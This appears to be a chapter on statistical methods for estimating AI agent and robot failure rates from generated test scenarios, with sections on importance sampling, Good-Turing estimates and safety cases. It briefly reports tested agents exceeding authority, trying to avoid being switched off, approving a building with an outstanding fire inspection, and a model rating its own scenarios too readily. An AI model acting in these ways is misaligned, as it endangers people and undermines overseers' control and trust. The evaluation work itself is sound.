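Uesato and colleagues used the method in 2018 on their simulated car and humanoid. They drew natural starting conditions at random and accepted each for testing with a probability that depended on its predicted chance of failure. In theory, the best acceptance probability is the square root of that chance, so a starting condition with a 1% predicted chance of failure is ten times as likely to be accepted as one with 0.01%. They counted an estimate as good if it was within a factor of three of the true failure rate, and measured how many runs each method needed to get a good estimate 95% of the time.

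| Agent | Random testing | Importance sampling | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 11,000 runs | 750 runs | about 15 times |
| Simulated humanoid | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs | 34 times |

These reductions are much smaller than the thousandfold reduction the predictor achieved when the goal was to find a single fall, because a risk estimate has to include every important kind of failure.

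The estimates also helped the researchers choose between versions of an agent. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid by random testing, 36 never fell, so they could not rank those 36. Using importance sampling, they identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one they chose by random testing.

To check their estimates, Uesato and colleagues ran the humanoid 20 million times and the car 5 million times. Few developers could afford to run a language-model agent that many times. Without such a check, a predictor that misses some failures will often produce an estimate that is too low, as the researchers acknowledge.

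The method also works on the random variation in a language model's answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often small open models give a harmful answer to a particular question. The researchers sampled from an altered model that gave such answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

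Estimation is harder for long agent runs because a run's weight is the product of its steps' weights. If the altered model is 10% more likely to take each of 100 actions, it is about 14,000 times more likely to produce the whole run. A few runs can then dominate the estimate.

Another method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into more common stages. If the cup stops within 10 cm of the edge in a tenth of runs, within 5 cm in a tenth of those, and falls in a tenth of those, the failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. The tester estimates each stage separately, starting new runs from the ones that came closest to failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) adapted this idea to the internal activity of very small language models. Its method did well when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad, but another method that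 tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were much worse. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous machine might reasonably prefer the method that tended to overestimate.

### When the natural probabilities are wrong

All these estimates depend on knowing how often each condition occurs in use. If 5% of real tables are slippery rather than 1%, failures on them add 1 percentage point to the robot's overall failure rate, five times the original estimate. Running the test a million times would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

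The conditions that matter aren't always obvious. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A tester who guesses how customers phrase a request may therefore get the risk badly wrong.

A tester can reuse the same runs with different probabilities. In the cup example, replacing 1% with 5% changes the weight of each failure from 0.02 to 0.1. A developer unsure which probability is right could report a failure rate of 0.2–1% and explain which assumption produces each end of the range. This doesn't work for attacks, which have no stable natural frequency because attackers choose situations in which the agent fails and will change their choice when the developer fixes the fault.

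### Estimating how many failures are still new

A failure rate doesn't show whether the tester has found most of the robot's failure modes. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, addresses this with a simple count:

share of further failures that will be of a new kind ≈ (modes seen exactly once) / (failures sampled).

If 200 randomly sampled failures include 30 modes that each appear only once, about 30/200 = 15% of further failures should have new modes. This is because each of the 200 failures was equally likely to come last, and 30 of them have a mode that doesn't appear among the other 199.

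*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this reasoning to software testing from ecology, where researchers use the rare species in a sample to estimate how much of a rainforest's insect life they have yet to find. The 15% is a share of failures, so the number of unknown modes behind it could be three or three thousand. If the robot fails in 2% of runs, the chance that the next run reveals a new mode is 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.3%.

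With only 200 failures, the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds for any distribution. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln 80 / N),

where N is the number of failures sampled. For N = 200 this is 0.36, so the guarantee places the true share anywhere between 0% and 51%. The actual error will usually be smaller, but guaranteeing an error below five percentage points would take more than 10,000 failures.

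The result also depends on how finely people divide failures into modes. "Drops the cup" is one mode, but it could be split into dozens, such as "drops a blue cup on a dark table", most of them seen once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement produced 78 categories. With still finer divisions, about 95% of the probability lay in categories with fewer than five examples. Testers should therefore choose the grouping rule before counting.

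One run can also reveal several modes. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe an imaginary program whose 100th test reaches a long, unexplored section of code. The number of pieces of code seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, which raises the Good-Turing estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, an impossible value for a probability. They instead count the tests that reach at least one piece of code seen exactly once. There are three such tests, so the estimate becomes 3/100 = 0.03.

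### Why adaptive search breaks the estimate

The Good-Turing formula assumes that the chance of meeting each failure mode stays the same throughout the test. A searcher changes those chances whenever it learns from a result. Suppose it finds that the robot fails when a child runs past, and 190 of its 200 recorded failures end up being versions of that scene. If exactly two other modes appear only once, the formula estimates a 1% chance that the next failure will be of a new mode. That estimate reflects the searcher's focus on one scene and is a poor guide to the failures that families will encounter.

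The searcher may also get better at finding new failure modes as it learns. Böhme (2018) tested six programs with an adaptive fuzzer and found that the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more tests. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) concluded that standard estimates substantially understate the remaining risk in such searches. An engineer who relies on them might stop a test that should run orders of magnitude longer.

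The same caution applies to language-model searchers. Of the 1,244 failures that ProbeAgent explained, 361 were the only example of their group, so the formula would give an estimate of 29%. But ProbeAgent chose its tasks to provoke failures in 22 different configurations, so this figure doesn't predict what any one agent's users will encounter. A practical compromise is to reserve part of the budget for random scenarios and apply the formula only to the failures found in them.

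### What people still choose

Every estimate so far concerns scenarios that the generator could have produced. People decide what those are, even when a program does the rest.

| What people choose | Example for the household robot | What the choice can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Lighting, friction and weight of the cup | Failures with wet cups, if nobody listed wetness |
| Ranges | Cups from 150 to 450 grams | Failures with a 600-gram jug |
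| Probabilities | 1% of tables are slippery | A higher risk in homes with polished tables |
| Definition of failure | The cup touches the floor | Hot tea spilled on a child's hand |
| Validity constraint | The cup must start fully on a surface | Failures with a cup that already overhangs the edge |
| Seed examples | Seven scenes with knives and flames | Quiet hazards, such as medicine within reach |

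ForesightSafety-SAGE is a good example because its creators describe it as fully automated. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, built it to test agents that use simulated tools:

1. The researchers divided unsafe behaviour into five broad types and 16 narrower categories, such as exceeding authority or trusting misleading information.
2. For each category, a written specification set out how the failure happens, what the agent may and may not do, and how a judge should decide.
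3. Experts wrote seven complete scenarios per category as seeds.
4. GPT-5.4 used the specification and seeds to write 100 more candidates per category.
5. Claude Opus 4.7 helped to score the candidates, and a program kept 60 per category while limiting similar subjects and tools.

This left 16 × (7 + 60) = 1,072 scenarios. The model wrote 960 of them, or about 90%, but all belong to categories that people chose. In one scenario, a summary lists a building as having passed every inspection, but the original records show a fire-safety inspection is still outstanding. The tested agent looked up the records, then approved the building anyway.

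Across 12 agents, an average of 47.1% of runs were unsafe. This average gives all 16 categories equal weight because each contains 67 scenarios, but in real offices misleading summaries may be far more or far less common than attempts to avoid being switched off.

Conversation length, another human choice, also affected the results. The main test allowed four turns, which was too few to reveal some failures. When Jia and colleagues allowed ten turns in 180 of the scenarios, the unsafe share rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. In the category for errors that build up over many steps, it rose from 62.9% to 80.0%.

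### Assumptions inherited from a language model

GPT-5.4 wrote most of the ForesightSafety-SAGE scenarios, built the tools, played the person putting pressure on the agent, and served as the main judge. If its training data contained little about some kind of harm, it could fail to write scenarios about that harm, to apply the right pressure, and to recognise the result. Three other judges, two of them from other companies, usually agreed with its verdicts, so those verdicts are less likely to be peculiar to GPT-5.4. But the other judges saw the same scenarios, so their agreement isn't evidence about scenarios that GPT-5.4 didn't write.

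A model's scenarios can also reflect habits that have nothing to do with danger. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, had a language model place obstacles in a circular room to test a simulated robot. The model tended to place them along eight evenly spaced directions, in shapes such as circles, lines and T-junctions, and usually used the maximum number. Random placement covered the room much more evenly. The model evidently associated difficulty with crowded, regular patterns, so it would be a poor way to find a failure caused by two obstacles at an odd angle.

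### How far the remedies help

Using several generators should reduce the effect of any one model's biases. Hodge and colleagues propose switching between language models, though they haven't tested whether this improves coverage. They did use a different model to criticise the scenarios, after noticing that the first model approved its own work too readily.

Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, can estimate how many failure modes two generators have both missed. If one generator finds 40 failure modes, another finds 30, and 20 are common to both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two have found 50 between them, so about ten remain. This assumes that the generators search independently. Two models that learned from similar text will tend to find and miss the same modes, which makes the estimate too low. Little overlap doesn't prove independence, since chance alone could explain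 most of the non-overlapping failures in NRT-Bench.

Accident records don't have a language model's biases, and they can show how often conditions occur, which is information importance sampling needs. But Hodge and colleagues note that methods based on crash reports work only where such reports exist, and a new kind of machine has few accidents to study. Records of human accidents won't include errors that only a robot would make, and reports tend to leave out near misses.

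A language model that writes environments as code can create situations outside any fixed list of settings. In the survival game that Mitsides and colleagues used for training, the model wrote programs that changed the landscape, the starting equipment, the goal and the rules of combat. People still supplied the game engine, the first levels, the background information and the instructions for making changes. The system accepted a level if its code ran without errors. That doesn't show that the level is realistic, so scenarios for a household robot would need a separate check.

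Expert review is best at removing bad scenarios. Two students with a background in AI each reviewed 160 of the model-written scenarios in ForesightSafety-SAGE, and they judged the scenario acceptable in 307 of their 320 verdicts. The verdicts on agents' behaviour were less certain. Pairs of students who judged 160 runs agreed with each other on 80% of them, and their individual labels matched GPT-5.4's 78.1% of the time.

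Reviewers who see only the finished scenarios can't easily notice what is missing. A developer could ask nurses, parents or plant operators to list hazards before they see any generated scenarios, then check what share of those hazards the generator covered. A low share would be a clear warning of gaps, but a high share would be weaker evidence of good coverage, because the experts and the generator may have overlooked the same hazards.

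### Generated scenarios in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, such as "the robot avoids collisions", and divides it into smaller claims until a test or an analysis can support each one. Engineers already write safety cases for machines that can injure people when they fail, so a safety case is a natural place to use the results of generated scenarios as evidence.

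ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't handle the situation, for example when a camera fails to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. As Hodge and colleagues describe it, the standard classifies scenarios by whether they are safe and whether engineers know about them. Engineers have to identify the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, verify that the vehicle handles known dangers, and look for unknown ones.

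Hodge and colleagues designed their framework to produce evidence for this process. They tested a robot whose conventional controller was trained by reinforcement learning to visit numbered tiles in order while avoiding obstacles. One language model wrote each layout, another criticised it, and the robot attempted it 50 times in a simulator. If the robot did badly, the first model wrote similar layouts, and otherwise it tried something new. The language model's layouts led to more collisions and more failed runs than random ones, with 512 layouts from each method.

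When a layout reveals an unexpected danger, the scenario moves from the "unknown and unsafe" category to "known and unsafe". Engineers can then correct the fault, retest the robot and argue that the scenario is now safe. An inspector can use the saved layout and results to repeat the failure.

Crowding near the robot's starting point may not be the only cause of the failures. Hodge and colleagues list dense clusters of obstacles there as a trigger, and two of the worst layouts had such a cluster. But one of these layouts was a revision of the other and, according to the model's description, had fewer obstacles near the start. Collisions fell from 144 to 89 in the revised layout, while failed runs rose from 7 to 22 out of 50. A safety case should therefore include tests that vary one feature at a time. Some layouts also contained more obstacles than the rules allowed, so the validity checks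 needed improvement.

The researchers state that their framework has no absolute measure of coverage. Its failures can support the claim that engineers found and corrected certain dangers, but a safety case also needs evidence about the dangers they didn't find. For the household robot, the argument might combine several kinds of test:

| Claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The robot handles the dangers already found | New variants of each corrected failure | The variants may all come from one generator |
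| Drops are rarer than a stated limit | Random runs and the 3/n rule, or importance sampling | The assumed frequencies may be wrong |
| Most further failures will be of known kinds | The Good-Turing estimate from random runs | The estimate needs many failures and a fixed grouping rule |
| Simulated results apply to real homes | Matching tests with a real robot, including scenes it should pass | Real tests are few and exclude the most dangerous scenes |

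ISO 21448 covers road vehicles, so a developer of household robots or control-room agents can use its structure but can't claim that following it is enough to show that the system is safe. Language-model agents also change more often than cars do. A new model, prompt or tool can invalidate the evidence in every row of the table, and the developer then has to repeat the tests.

A developer can use the safety case to restrict the robot's use in conditions where evidence is lacking. If wet tables have never been tested, for example, the developer can require the robot to stop and call a person when it detects one. Every test of that rule should include tables that are wet but look dry, because the rule works only if the robot detects the water.
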